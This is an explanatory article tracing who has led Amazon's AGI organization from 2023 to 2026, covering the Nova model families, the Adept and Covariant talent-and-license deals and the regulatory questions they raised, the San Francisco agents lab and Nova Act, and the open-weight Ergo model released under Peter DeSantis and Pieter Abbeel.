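# Who has led Amazon's AGI organization, from Rohit Prasad to Peter DeSantis

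## Rohit Prasad and the Nova models, 2023 to 2025

Amazon formed its AGI organization in 2023 to build its large AI models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. Rohit Prasad built the organization and led it until the end of 2025. As of December 2026, Peter DeSantis is responsible for the models. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) gives his title as senior vice president for foundational AI models, custom silicon and quantum computing. Under DeSantis, the researcher Pieter Abbeel runs Frontier Model Research, the team behind Ergo, a model that Amazon released on 1 December with trained parameters that anyone can download (Amazon, 2026).

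A frontier model is among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so it can lose the label within months. Bedrock is a product that gives customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, access to models made by Amazon and other firms. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as operating a web browser, rather than only answering as a plain chatbot does.

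### From Alexa to a central team

Prasad joined Amazon in 2013, after 14 years in research and development, to work on what became the Alexa voice assistant. He was Alexa's head scientist from its earliest days. In November 2022 two senior Alexa executives, Tom Taylor and Debra Chrapaty, left the company and Prasad took charge of the whole product. OpenAI released ChatGPT that month.

Amazon already had large language models. Chief executive Andy Jassy had announced one family, Titan, in his April 2023 letter to shareholders (Fortune, 2023), and other teams had built or were building their own. In the summer of 2023, Jassy decided to "pool some resources centrally" for the most ambitious models and put Prasad in charge, according to an internal email that the trade site Voicebot quoted in *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023). Prasad would report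 directly to Jassy. Another executive, Daniel Rausch, took over Alexa's product and business teams, though Prasad remained involved in the assistant's development.

His new title was senior vice president and head scientist for artificial general intelligence. *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025) describes an effort led almost entirely by executives who, like Prasad, came from Alexa and were scrambling for a model good enough to revive the assistant. At the end of his tenure, the AGI organization still oversaw Alexa's underlying AI as well as Amazon's own models, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025).

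In late 2023, the press reported that Amazon was training a very large model code-named Olympus. Amazon never sold a product under that name, and for more than a year the organization had little to show in public. Amazon announced a more conversational Alexa in September 2023 but had still not released it by December 2024. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's top AI exec says industry concerns that LLMs have 'hit a wall'*, attributed the delays to problems ranging from the company's organizational structure to the assistant's slow responses. Employees who spoke to Fortune in mid-2024 also blamed a shortage of suitable data, and recalled Prasad urging the team to "get some magic" out of the model.

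### The first Nova family, December 2024

Amazon announced the organization's first public models, a family of six called Nova, in December 2024 at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference. Micro handled only text and was the fastest and cheapest to run. Lite and Pro also accepted images, documents and video, and answered in text. Canvas generated and edited images. Reel made six-second video clips from a written prompt or a reference picture. Premier, intended for the most complex reasoning, was due in early 2025 (Amazon, 2024).

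Amazon built the three text-producing models using a method that was standard by then. It first trained them on a large mixture of licensed, proprietary, open-source and public data covering more than 200 languages. It then fine-tuned them on example instructions and answers, and finally on human preferences between competing answers.

The results put Nova Pro among the good models of late 2024 but mostly behind the best. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) reports that it scored 76.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.5%. On college-level questions with pictures, Nova Pro scored 61.7% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70.4%. Nova Pro did better with video and with text inside images. It scored 77.8 for captioning video clips, against 64.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

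Speed was the stronger selling point, at least for the small models. Micro produced 210 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 64 for Anthropic's small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two scored about the same in mathematics. Pro produced 100 tokens per second, nearly twice as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but well below GPT-4o's 163. Small differences in the accuracy scores deserve little weight, since Amazon took many of the rivals' scores from their makers' own reports, which did not always use the same prompting.

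Amazon said the Nova models cost at least 75% less than comparable ones on its cloud. It sold them to developers and businesses through Bedrock, but it also built them for its own use. Prasad said Amazon had about 1,000 generative AI applications under way internally (quoted in Fortune, 2024), and some of those teams had needs that outside suppliers did not meet. When Sharon Goldman of Fortune asked why Amazon had not simply turned to Anthropic, in which it had invested billions, Prasad said that Prime Video wanted automatic video recaps of past seasons and that the advertising business wanted models that could generate clips (Goldman, 2024, *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*).

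### Nova Premier, April 2025

Premier came out on 30 April 2025, a month later than planned. It took in text, images and video and produced text. It could process a million tokens at once, enough for a 90-minute video or a document of more than 400 pages. Amazon meant it for complex work and as a "teacher" for distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. A customer could use Premier to make a version of Micro or Lite that was nearly as accurate as Premier on one narrow task and much cheaper to run.

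In its model card for Nova Premier, Amazon (2025) compared the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Premier scored higher than both models at reading documents (56.9, against 47.9 and 53.4) and counting objects in pictures, and it generated text faster. It scored lower than both in general knowledge, graduate-level science and a 2025 mathematics competition, where it got 16% and GPT-4.5 got 30%. The card also covers the model's safety evaluation, the first under a framework Amazon published that year.

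AWS said Premier equalled or beat others in its class on about half of 17 benchmarks. That class was "non-reasoning" models, which answer without first working through a problem at length. The comparison favored Premier, because Anthropic sold Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking mode and Amazon compared Premier against it with that mode switched off. *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model*, an article on the technology site Neowin, concluded that Premier was not state of the art.

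### Nova 2, December 2025

Amazon announced the second generation of Nova models at re:Invent on 2 December 2025. The new models added reasoning, and developers could turn "extended thinking" off or set it to low, medium or high to balance speed and cost against accuracy.

The Nova 2 family had four models. Nova 2 Lite accepted text, images and video, produced text, and was meant for everyday jobs such as customer-service chatbots and document processing. Nova 2 Pro also accepted audio and was meant for harder work, such as long documents, multi-step planning and software engineering. Nova 2 Sonic was a speech-to-speech model for live conversation. Nova 2 Omni accepted every kind of input the others did and could produce text or images, which Amazon called an industry first. A marketing team, for example, could get both copy and images from one model. Pro and Omni were available only as early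 previews.

Lite may have been the most impressive of the four. According to the Nova 2 technical report, this small model beat Premier, Amazon's flagship from seven months earlier, at multi-step problems and agent tasks, while costing a seventh as much and running up to five times as fast. In a blind test with 1,000 prompts, human judges preferred Omni's images to those of the older Nova Canvas about 86% of the time and to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 39% of the time, counting ties as half.

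Amazon claimed that Nova 2 Pro matched or exceeded the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "across broad benchmarks", but the scores were more mixed. Pro beat all five rival models at following complicated instructions and at a simulated telecom help desk, where an agent has to use tools and deal with a customer. It trailed all five on two standard tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. Its headline software engineering score of 70% depended on extra computation when answering and on Amazon's own agent software. Pro scored 61.5% without them.

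The table uses Amazon's published figures to give a rough comparison of the three generations. Each Nova score is followed by the score of the best rival Amazon listed in the same class.

| Nova model | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, December 2024 | 46.9; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58.0 | – | 92.1; Gemini 1.5 Pro 91.7 |
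| Premier, April 2025 | 57.1; GPT-4.5 71.4 | 42.4; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.3 | 91.5; GPT-4.5 93.3 |
| 2 Pro, December 2025 | 81.4; Gemini 3 Pro Preview 91.9 | 61.5; Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.2 | 80.2; GPT-5 73.1 |

The first science score is for the full question set, the later two are for a selection from it, and the last instruction-following score is from a different test. Even so, the science scores show that Prasad's organization was improving about as fast as the leaders but not catching up. Nova gained about 30 points in a year and remained 10 to 15 points behind the best competitor.

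### Nova Forge

The product Prasad talked about most that week was Nova Forge, a service that let a company make its own variant of Nova. It cost $100,000 a year, according to BusinessGhana's *AWS doubles down on custom LLMs*. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) listed Booking.com, Sony, Reddit and Nomura Research Institute among the first customers.

Prasad began his case for it with the three options businesses already had. They could fine-tune a closed model, which changes its behavior only slightly. They could take an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, and train it further on their own data. But without the original training data to mix in, such a model tends to lose general skills as it learns the new material. Or they could build a model from scratch, which few can afford.

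Forge gave customers saved copies of Nova from early, middle and late stages of its training. A customer picked a stage and blended its own data with data Amazon had curated. Prasad said in SiliconANGLE's *Nova Forge aims to close AI's domain knowledge gap* (2025) that the blending lets the model keep its general intelligence while it becomes an expert in the customer's field. He said starting early matters because a model learns most readily then.

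Reddit, the showcase customer, was training a Nova variant on 23 years of moderation records. Prasad told SiliconANGLE that Reddit had been able to replace six specialized models with one. Reddit's technology chief, Chris Slowe, sounded enthusiastic but described the work as unfinished. He told the journalist Alex Heath that a training run the week before was "looking really promising". Heath's article, *Amazon's bet that AI benchmarks don't matter*, reported that the single model was still a goal. Slowe did not mind that Nova did not lead on general benchmarks. He wanted a model that understood Reddit and that no supplier could change without warning.

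### Many models instead of one

Amazon chose to offer a range of cheap, fast and adaptable models rather than depend on a single leading one. Jassy explained the choice at the first Nova launch, arguing that computing costs matter a lot once a company uses AI at scale, and that customers care about response times as much as raw ability. Amazon's own developers had surprised him by using Claude, Llama, Mistral and in-house models side by side. The analyst Ben Thompson saw Amazon's approach as the usual AWS strategy, a bet that AI would become a commodity that customers buy based on price and choice.

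Prasad called his organization the "model factory". In an interview at an October 2025 conference, which the venture capital firm Madrona wrote up as *Inside Amazon's Model Factory*, he said it could release many models quickly; it had released eight in eight months. Amazon's internal applications were to serve as "gyms", where models would practice on real work and learn from the outcome. He said that no one model does everything well, so it made sense for Bedrock to sell Claude alongside Nova.

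By December 2025, Amazon had released twelve models under Prasad, and tens of thousands of companies were using them, according to a memo from Jassy that Amazon published that month. The education company DeepLearning.AI judged in *Amazon Steps Forward* that Nova 2 had made Amazon more competitive.

Some developers argued from the start that quality mattered more than cost, because a low price doesn't make up for an application's mistakes. Nova also ranked low with general users. In late November 2025, the previous version was 79th on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers.

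Prasad responded by rejecting the benchmarks, telling Heath (2025) in *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* that "none of these benchmarks are real." He argued that a fair test would require every developer to train on the same data and nobody to see the questions beforehand. He was right that leaked questions can inflate scores. But Heath thought the stance convenient given Nova's rank, and Amazon's own Nova 2 report devotes many pages to benchmark results. Slowe made a better argument for Nova, that a specialist model need not top a general ranking. That argument holds for moderation at Reddit but is weaker for a group assigned in 2023 to build Amazon's most ambitious models. GeekWire wrote in December 2025 that the industry still generally saw Amazon as a fast follower, behind OpenAI and Google.

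Prasad's title included "artificial general intelligence", but he spoke about the idea modestly. He told GeekWire that Silicon Valley liked to portray AGI as "some kind of a god power", and that he was after generally intelligent systems that customers could specialize for their own purposes. He did not think progress on language models was running out, and told Fortune in December 2024 that each time the field nears a wall, "there's a new dimension". He also had in mind a concrete milestone, an AI that could do, at expert level, everything a person can do through a computer. The Nova product closest to that goal was Nova Act, an agent for operating web browsers, which came from a separate lab in San Francisco.

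## The San Francisco agents lab and the startup deals behind it, 2024 to 2026

The San Francisco lab grew out of Adept, a startup that David Luan and other researchers from OpenAI and Google founded in 2022 to build agents. Luan had run research and engineering at OpenAI for three years and then led Google's work on large language models. Adept's software carried out written requests by operating the programs on a user's computer. For example, a recruiter could ask it to find promising candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a Salesforce database, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, an article by DeepLearning.AI.

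Investors put about $414 million into Adept and valued it at more than $1 billion, but it never had a successful commercial product. It also could not keep paying to train its own models without raising more money. The company explored a sale to several potential buyers, including Meta. Garfinkle and Goldman (2024), in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say*, reported discussions with Microsoft ten days before Amazon's deal became public.

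### How the Adept deal worked

In an acquihire, as the term is used here, a larger company hires the people it wants from a startup and pays to license its technology, but the startup's existing owners keep the company. Microsoft had done this with Inflection AI in March 2024, hiring most of its employees and agreeing to pay about $650 million in licensing fees.

Amazon's deal with Adept became public on 28 June 2024. Luan and four other co-founders, Augustus Odena, Kelsey Szot, Maxwell Nye and Erich Elsen, moved to Amazon with about two-thirds of Adept's employees. Luan took charge of a team called AGI Autonomy and reported to Rohit Prasad (Reuters, *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says*, 2024).

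Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. The license was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using all of it.

Adept stayed in business with a much smaller staff, which Amazon put at about 20 people, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Zach Brock, the head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten continued as head of product. The company planned to sell agents to businesses and give up its expensive attempt to build general intelligence.

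The payments are less certain because the figures come from unnamed sources. Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024) reported that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would roughly recover their $414 million. Amazon did not pay the investors directly. According to Semafor's sources, Adept's founders did not want their backers to lose money and arranged to repay them with funds from Amazon, and Luan oversaw the process.

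Luan later defended the arrangement, as Ha (2025) reports in *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*. He said he hoped people would remember him "more as being an AI research innovator rather than a deal structure innovator", but he considered it "perfectly rational" for companies like Amazon to gather talent and computing power in one place. He said he left his own company, Adept, because he did not want it to become a seller of small models to businesses. He wanted to work on the research problems he thought still had to be solved to reach AGI, and these needed far more computing power than a startup could afford.

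### Covariant and Pieter Abbeel

Amazon made a similar deal two months later with Covariant, a robotics startup. It hired three of the founders, Pieter Abbeel, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, along with about a quarter of the staff, and took a non-exclusive license to Covariant's robot models. Abbeel is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, known for work on robots that learn from demonstrations and from trial and error. He was also an early researcher at OpenAI.

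Covariant's models guided robot arms in warehouses, where the hard part is picking objects of many shapes from a cluttered bin. Its best-known model, RFM-1, learned from text, images, video and recordings of robots at work. Given a picture of a bin and a proposed arm movement, it could generate a video of the likely result, which let a robot compare several grips before trying one. Workers could give it instructions in plain English.

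Amazon had an obvious use for this work because it runs one of the world's largest fleets of warehouse robots. Abbeel first worked there in robotics as an Amazon Scholar, a title the company gives to academics who keep their university positions while working for it. He later took a central role in its work on language models.

*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) calls the transaction an acquisition. GeekWire describes it as a license and a set of hires, and The Decoder's *Amazon opens new AI agent research lab in San Francisco* uses the phrase "license and hire". It was a license and hire, not an acquisition, and the difference matters to competition regulators.

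### The question of merger review

American law requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large merger, then wait while the agencies decide whether to investigate further. In 2024 this requirement generally applied to deals worth more than $119.5 million. Buying Adept for close to the amount its investors were to get back would have far exceeded that threshold. But hiring people requires no notice, and a non-exclusive license generally does not either.

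Senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren objected to the Adept deal within two weeks. In a July 2024 letter, they called it a "reverse acqui-hire" because, in their view, Amazon had hired the employees and so had effectively acquired the company without the filings. They also saw a conflict of interest. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Adept had been competing with Anthropic to build large general-purpose models. They asked the FTC to investigate the deal on the same basis as its existing investigation of Microsoft and Inflection.

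By 16 July the FTC had asked Amazon for more details, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. CNBC confirmed the informal inquiry through an unnamed source, and Semafor confirmed that the agency had sent Amazon a list of questions. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment to Reuters. Such an inquiry is a request for information and need not lead to a formal investigation or penalty.

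Amazon responded that it had not acquired Adept, because it had no interest in owning the company's business or technology. Semafor found this plausible. Adept had people, a sales business and some models that were likely to be obsolete soon. Amazon could have hired the researchers and paid them large bonuses, leaving the investors with nothing. On this view, the extra money was a courtesy to the investors, whose goodwill the founders might need again.

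The argument is stronger on Amazon's motives than on the deal's effect. Adept stopped competing to build general models because the people who could build them had left, regardless of who owned its shares. But Adept was already short of money and looking for a buyer, so it might not have lasted as a competitor anyway. The senators did not address that possibility in their letter. A ban on such deals would not be simple to write either, since researchers are free to change jobs, and the FTC itself had argued in 2023 that this freedom was good for competition.

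In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger under British law, so structuring a deal as hiring does not necessarily avoid review. The regulator cleared the deal because it saw no realistic threat to competition. Much less is public about the American inquiry into Adept. When Luan left Amazon in February 2026, GeekWire said only that the FTC had reportedly examined the deal in 2024. The concern about avoiding review applies equally to Covariant, where Amazon also combined hires with a license.

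### A small lab with one main bet

Luan and Abbeel announced Amazon's AGI SF Lab in December 2024, the same month as the first Nova models. Luan led the lab, and the former Adept employees formed its first team. He and Abbeel wanted to add a few dozen people, including physicists, mathematicians and quantitative traders with no background in AI. They planned to keep the lab small so that each researcher would have more computing power, and to give teams the freedom to pursue risky, long-term research.

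The lab's task, narrower than its name suggests, was to develop "useful AI agents that can take actions in the digital and physical worlds." Most of the AGI organization was training models to answer well, while Luan's group worked on getting them to carry out tasks reliably. He told GeekWire in 2025 that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence."

His main bet was combining language models with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. A language model is first trained to predict text that people have written. This teaches it what an airline's booking page is for, but gives it little practice at recovering after it clicks on the wrong date. With reinforcement learning, the model tries to make the booking many times. A program checks each result, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely.

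The lab's agents practiced on simulated websites and business software, which Prasad called "gyms". On a simulated airline site, an agent can fail thousands of times without buying a real ticket. The simulation also records exactly what the agent did, so a program can check whether it booked the right flight. However, an agent may learn patterns specific to the simulation and then make mistakes on a real site with a different layout, so the practice has to cover a wide variety of sites and tasks.

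The bet on reinforcement learning also explains Abbeel's part in the announcement. A robot arm reaching into a bin and an agent filling in a web form both have to choose a series of actions, see what happens and correct their mistakes. The founders hoped methods developed for screens would eventually carry over to robots, but the lab's first major product worked only in a web browser.

### How Nova Act works

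In March 2025 Amazon released a research preview of Nova Act, a model and a toolkit for developers. A developer writes a short Python program containing instructions in plain English, such as "search for a coffee maker" or "add the first result to the cart". For each instruction, the model receives a screenshot of the browser window, chooses an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling, and then receives a new screenshot showing the result. This repeats until the model marks the step as complete. Conventional code can handle the parts that need no judgment, such as entering a password or repeating a step for every item on a list.

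Many agents at the time took one broad request and planned the whole task themselves. Amazon advised developers to break the work into small steps, because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Small steps also let a developer see where a run went wrong and add a check there.

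The early reliability figures for Nova Act came from Amazon, which reported scores above 90% in internal tests of page elements that agents often mishandle, including date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-up windows. Amazon also reported that Nova Act scored 94% on ScreenSpot Web Text, a test of finding the right piece of text on a web page, compared with 90% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 88% for OpenAI's computer-using agent. These tests measure single skills, and Amazon published no result at the time for WebVoyager, a more widely used test of complete tasks on real websites. The figures therefore gave little indication of how often Nova Act would finish a long job.

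Nova Act became generally available as an AWS service in December 2025. Amazon now claimed about 90% reliability on early customers' workflows, a more useful measure than how well the tool handles date pickers. But the figure was Amazon's own, and customers had chosen and adapted the work to suit the tool. At that rate, a company filling in thousands of forms would also have to do a lot of checking by hand.

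Luan said the customers included Hertz, the password manager 1Password and Amazon's own store. He also said that Nova Act had reached the top of REAL Bench, which tests agents on working copies of popular websites. In a post that CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* quoted, he wrote that "as the underdog" he found this "quite satisfying".

### Luan's departure and the end of the lab

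On 24 February 2026, Luan announced on LinkedIn that he would leave Amazon at the end of the week "to cook up something new." He said Amazon had offered him chances to take on more areas, but with AGI "so close", he had decided to spend all his time on teaching AI systems new capabilities. He wrote that he had "a bet for what's next" but did not describe it. Amazon declined to add anything to the post.

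With Luan's departure, four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined Amazon had left, according to GeekWire's review of LinkedIn profiles. Elsen had left after four months and was at the data company Databricks. Odena and Nye had each stayed about a year before becoming research scientists at Meta. Only Szot remained. In an acquihire, the larger company can keep its license even if the people it hired leave, as most of these founders did within two years.

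Luan wrote that his team would be "in great hands" with Peter DeSantis, who had taken over the wider AGI organization in December. Bryan Silverthorn, a director of applied science who had also come from Adept, continued to lead the research on training agent models. Luan also wrote that the technology and people of Adept, his old company, "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab." The moves to Meta are consistent with that claim but don't show that it holds for every lab.

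The lab lasted five more months. On 22 July 2026, Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs in the AGI organization (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*). The Information then reported that the San Francisco lab was closing. A spokesperson confirmed to GeekWire that Amazon was shutting the San Francisco site and said affected employees could look for other roles in the company. Research on frontier models would continue under Abbeel.

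The Information reported that the lab peaked at about 80 employees and that more than a dozen of the people hired from Adept had left. Amazon kept a frontier research team and closed the lab that specialized in agents, so The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* overstates the case in interpreting the closure as a retreat from a race that Amazon had never led. Still, the lab's founders had promised a "long-term commitment" to risky research, and Amazon closed the lab after about 19 months.

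Nova Act was still available on AWS in July 2026, after the lab had ended, and customers were using it. By then it was one of several agent products that Amazon sold.

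## Peter DeSantis, Pieter Abbeel and the move to one main model, December 2025 to December 2026

The San Francisco lab closed seven months into a wider reorganization. On 17 December 2025, Jassy told employees that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year and that Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive, would take over the AGI organization.

The news came as a surprise because Prasad had promoted Nova 2 at re:Invent two weeks earlier and, as GeekWire noted, gave no hint in an interview there that he was about to leave. *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership* (Nusca and Goldman, 2025) pointed to two years of press coverage suggesting that Amazon's Alexa and AGI work had fallen behind competitors. Disappointment with the results could plausibly explain the change, but Jassy praised Prasad warmly and said Prasad had chosen to leave.

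DeSantis had a broader job than Prasad. His new organization combined the Nova models and the AGI team with Amazon's quantum computing work and its custom chips, including Graviton general-purpose processors and Trainium AI chips. Like Prasad, he would report directly to Jassy.

In the same memo, which Amazon published, Jassy put Pieter Abbeel in charge of frontier model research, the team within the AGI organization that "builds the base model". A base model comes from the first and usually most expensive stage of training, and other teams then adapt it for particular uses. Abbeel, who had come to Amazon through the Covariant deal, also kept working with the robotics team. He was already a vice president and distinguished scientist, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Says New AI Leader Has ‘Unified Focus’*.

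### An infrastructure executive in charge of models

DeSantis joined Amazon in 1998. He led EC2, the service that rents out computing power over the internet, when it launched in 2006. In 2015 he led the purchase of Annapurna Labs, the company whose team designs Amazon's chips. He took over AWS's data centers and networks in 2016, and moved to its computing, storage and database services in 2021.

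DeSantis's first reason for putting models and chips under one leader is cost. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, and a company that designs its own chips may be able to do it more cheaply. The two groups also need to know each other's plans. Chips take years to build, so their designers have to guess what future models will require, and model researchers can improve the guess. Researchers who know what a coming chip will do well can start designing for it early. Otherwise they begin when the chip arrives, "and then you're waiting months and months", DeSantis said at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, in remarks that Amazon published. He wanted the groups "loosely coupled", so that neither would slow the other down.

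But DeSantis had no record of running research on large AI models. Good chips let researchers run more experiments, but someone still has to judge which ones are worth running. In an interview that Amazon published soon after his appointment, he said that chips were the business he knew best. On how Amazon's retail, advertising and Alexa teams should use Nova, he said his job was to "listen, learn" and make sure the company was building the right things. Cheaper computing also didn't address Nova's main weakness, because the models were already fast and inexpensive but trailed the leaders on accuracy.

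Abbeel's specialty, reinforcement learning, had become central to training agents, and DeSantis knew how to keep very large computing systems running. Dividing the work this way was sensible, but it made the quality of Amazon's models depend heavily on Abbeel's team.

### The wind-down of Nova

On 17 June 2026, DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the biggest and hardest jobs. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that he hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year." This was a modest target, since Amazon could meet it without having the best model.

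By then AWS had started to retire some of the Nova line. It moved Premier to "Legacy" status on 13 March, and the image generator Canvas and video generator Reel on 30 March, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. New customers cannot use a Legacy model, and existing customers have at least six months to switch before AWS turns it off.

On 22 July, Amazon confirmed that it was "eliminating some roles within parts of our AGI organization" to sharpen its focus. *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) reported that the company would not disclose how many people were affected. eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reported that the cuts included roles in data services, model customization and post-training (the later stages of training that turn a base model into a usable product).

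Six days later Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun phasing out most of its flagship Nova models, and it named Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. People and computing power were moving to Abbeel's team, by now called Frontier Model Research (FMR). Some employees said the four models were in "KTLO" ("keep the lights on") mode, an engineers' term for software that a company maintains but no longer prioritizes.

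In its reply to PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs*, Amazon did not dispute the shift of resources. It said that it was still investing in Nova, that it adjusts its range to what customers need, and that its commitment to building advanced models was "as strong as it's ever been."

The offerings that reportedly stayed in development were:

- Nova 2 Lite, the small model for everyday jobs
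- Nova 2 Sonic, the speech model
- Nova Forge, the service for making custom variants of Nova
- Nova Act, the browser agent

None of these generates images or video, although Prasad had once cited the advertising team's need for video clips as a reason for Amazon to build its own models.

The phrase "keep the lights on" overstated the support for three of the four models. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that Canvas and Reel reached end of life on 30 September, and AWS had scheduled Premier's for 14 September. Omni had no shutdown date.

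Premier's retirement was fairly ordinary, since the cheaper Nova 2 Lite had already outperformed it on some tasks. Omni's retirement is better evidence of a change in strategy, because Omni was less than eight months old and still in preview.

The change undid much of Prasad's "model factory". Jack Gold, a technology analyst quoted in *Amazon overhauls AI strategy*, thought Amazon could probably build one model to compete with OpenAI's or Google's, "but at what cost and how long to do so?" He believed the main motive was defensive. Google sells both cloud computing and its own strong model, Gemini, so customers who choose Gemini may take their cloud business to Google too.

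### Ergo

Amazon released the new model, Ergo, at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. Business Insider's sources had thought it might keep the Nova name. Matt Wood, AWS's chief AI and technology officer, said Ergo was the first model from a "production line" that Amazon had started building about 11 months earlier, shortly after DeSantis took over. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, reported that Amazon plans more models.

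Ergo is for software engineering and other long agent tasks. It can take in a million tokens at once and write up to 128,000. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 55 billion of them for each token.

This design is called a mixture of experts. Parts of the model consist of many smaller networks, the "experts", and a component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. The model can therefore hold as much knowledge as a very large one with roughly the computation of a much smaller one. It still needs the memory of a very large model, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so a company that downloads Ergo to run on its own machines will need a lot of hardware.

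On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. It produces more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chips, which Amazon says is over twice the speed of models with similar abilities. A version called Ergo Turbo reaches 2,200 tokens per second. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about four minutes on the standard version and 45 seconds on Turbo. The difference matters for agents, which repeatedly write, test and revise their work.

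Turbo splits the work between two kinds of chip. Trainium3 processes all the tokens of a prompt together, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, fetching the parameters it needs from memory at each step, so memory speed tends to limit its speed. Amazon's new Trainium3SR chip, which has a lot of fast memory on the chip itself, handles only this second part. Turbo is in limited preview. Millward reported that Amazon had not yet set a price and that DeSantis expected to add capacity in the new year.

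Customers may not get the same speed on other systems. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), noted that Amazon had optimized Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easy the model would initially be to run on others. Amazon does support vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running open-weight models.

### How good Ergo is

The scores Amazon published with the model are mixed. The table compares Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

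| Test | Who ran it | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software test) | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public science test) | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
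| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | Artificial Analysis | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |

Amazon ran two software engineering tests, and Ergo scored three points higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but 20 points lower on AI SWE. The AI SWE result may be more reliable, because developers can tune a model for a public test like DeepSWE, deliberately or not. AI SWE uses tasks from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design, and Amazon kept them out of Ergo's training.

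That makes AI SWE the better guide, although Amazon wrote the test and its researchers know the kind of work it contains. Any resulting bias would probably favor Ergo. It could account for some of Ergo's seven-point lead over Kimi, but would not easily explain its 20-point deficit against Opus 5.5.

Ergo falls furthest behind on the hardest work. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, scored 72.6 on Ultra Long Horizon, more than three times Ergo's score. Kimi also scored well above Ergo on the science test.

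Independent results are more favorable on everyday agent work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA, which is part of the index described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Ergo finished second on that benchmark among the open-weight models that Amazon listed and slightly ahead of both closed models in the table. It did less well on the Agent Arena Index, a separate ranking, where it placed first among American open-weight models by four points but fourth among all open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

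Ergo's cost advantage is also smaller than advertised, at least against its closest rival, Kimi. On AI SWE, Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task, while Kimi averaged $1.58 and 21.7 minutes. Ergo therefore cost about a tenth less and took about a third less time.

DeSantis gave a fair summary at re:Invent: "Ergo is not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models." He added that it was close to them and ahead of the best models from a few months before. On AI SWE, Ergo did beat the previous OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by 10 and 25 points respectively. It was close to the latest models on some tasks but far behind them on others.

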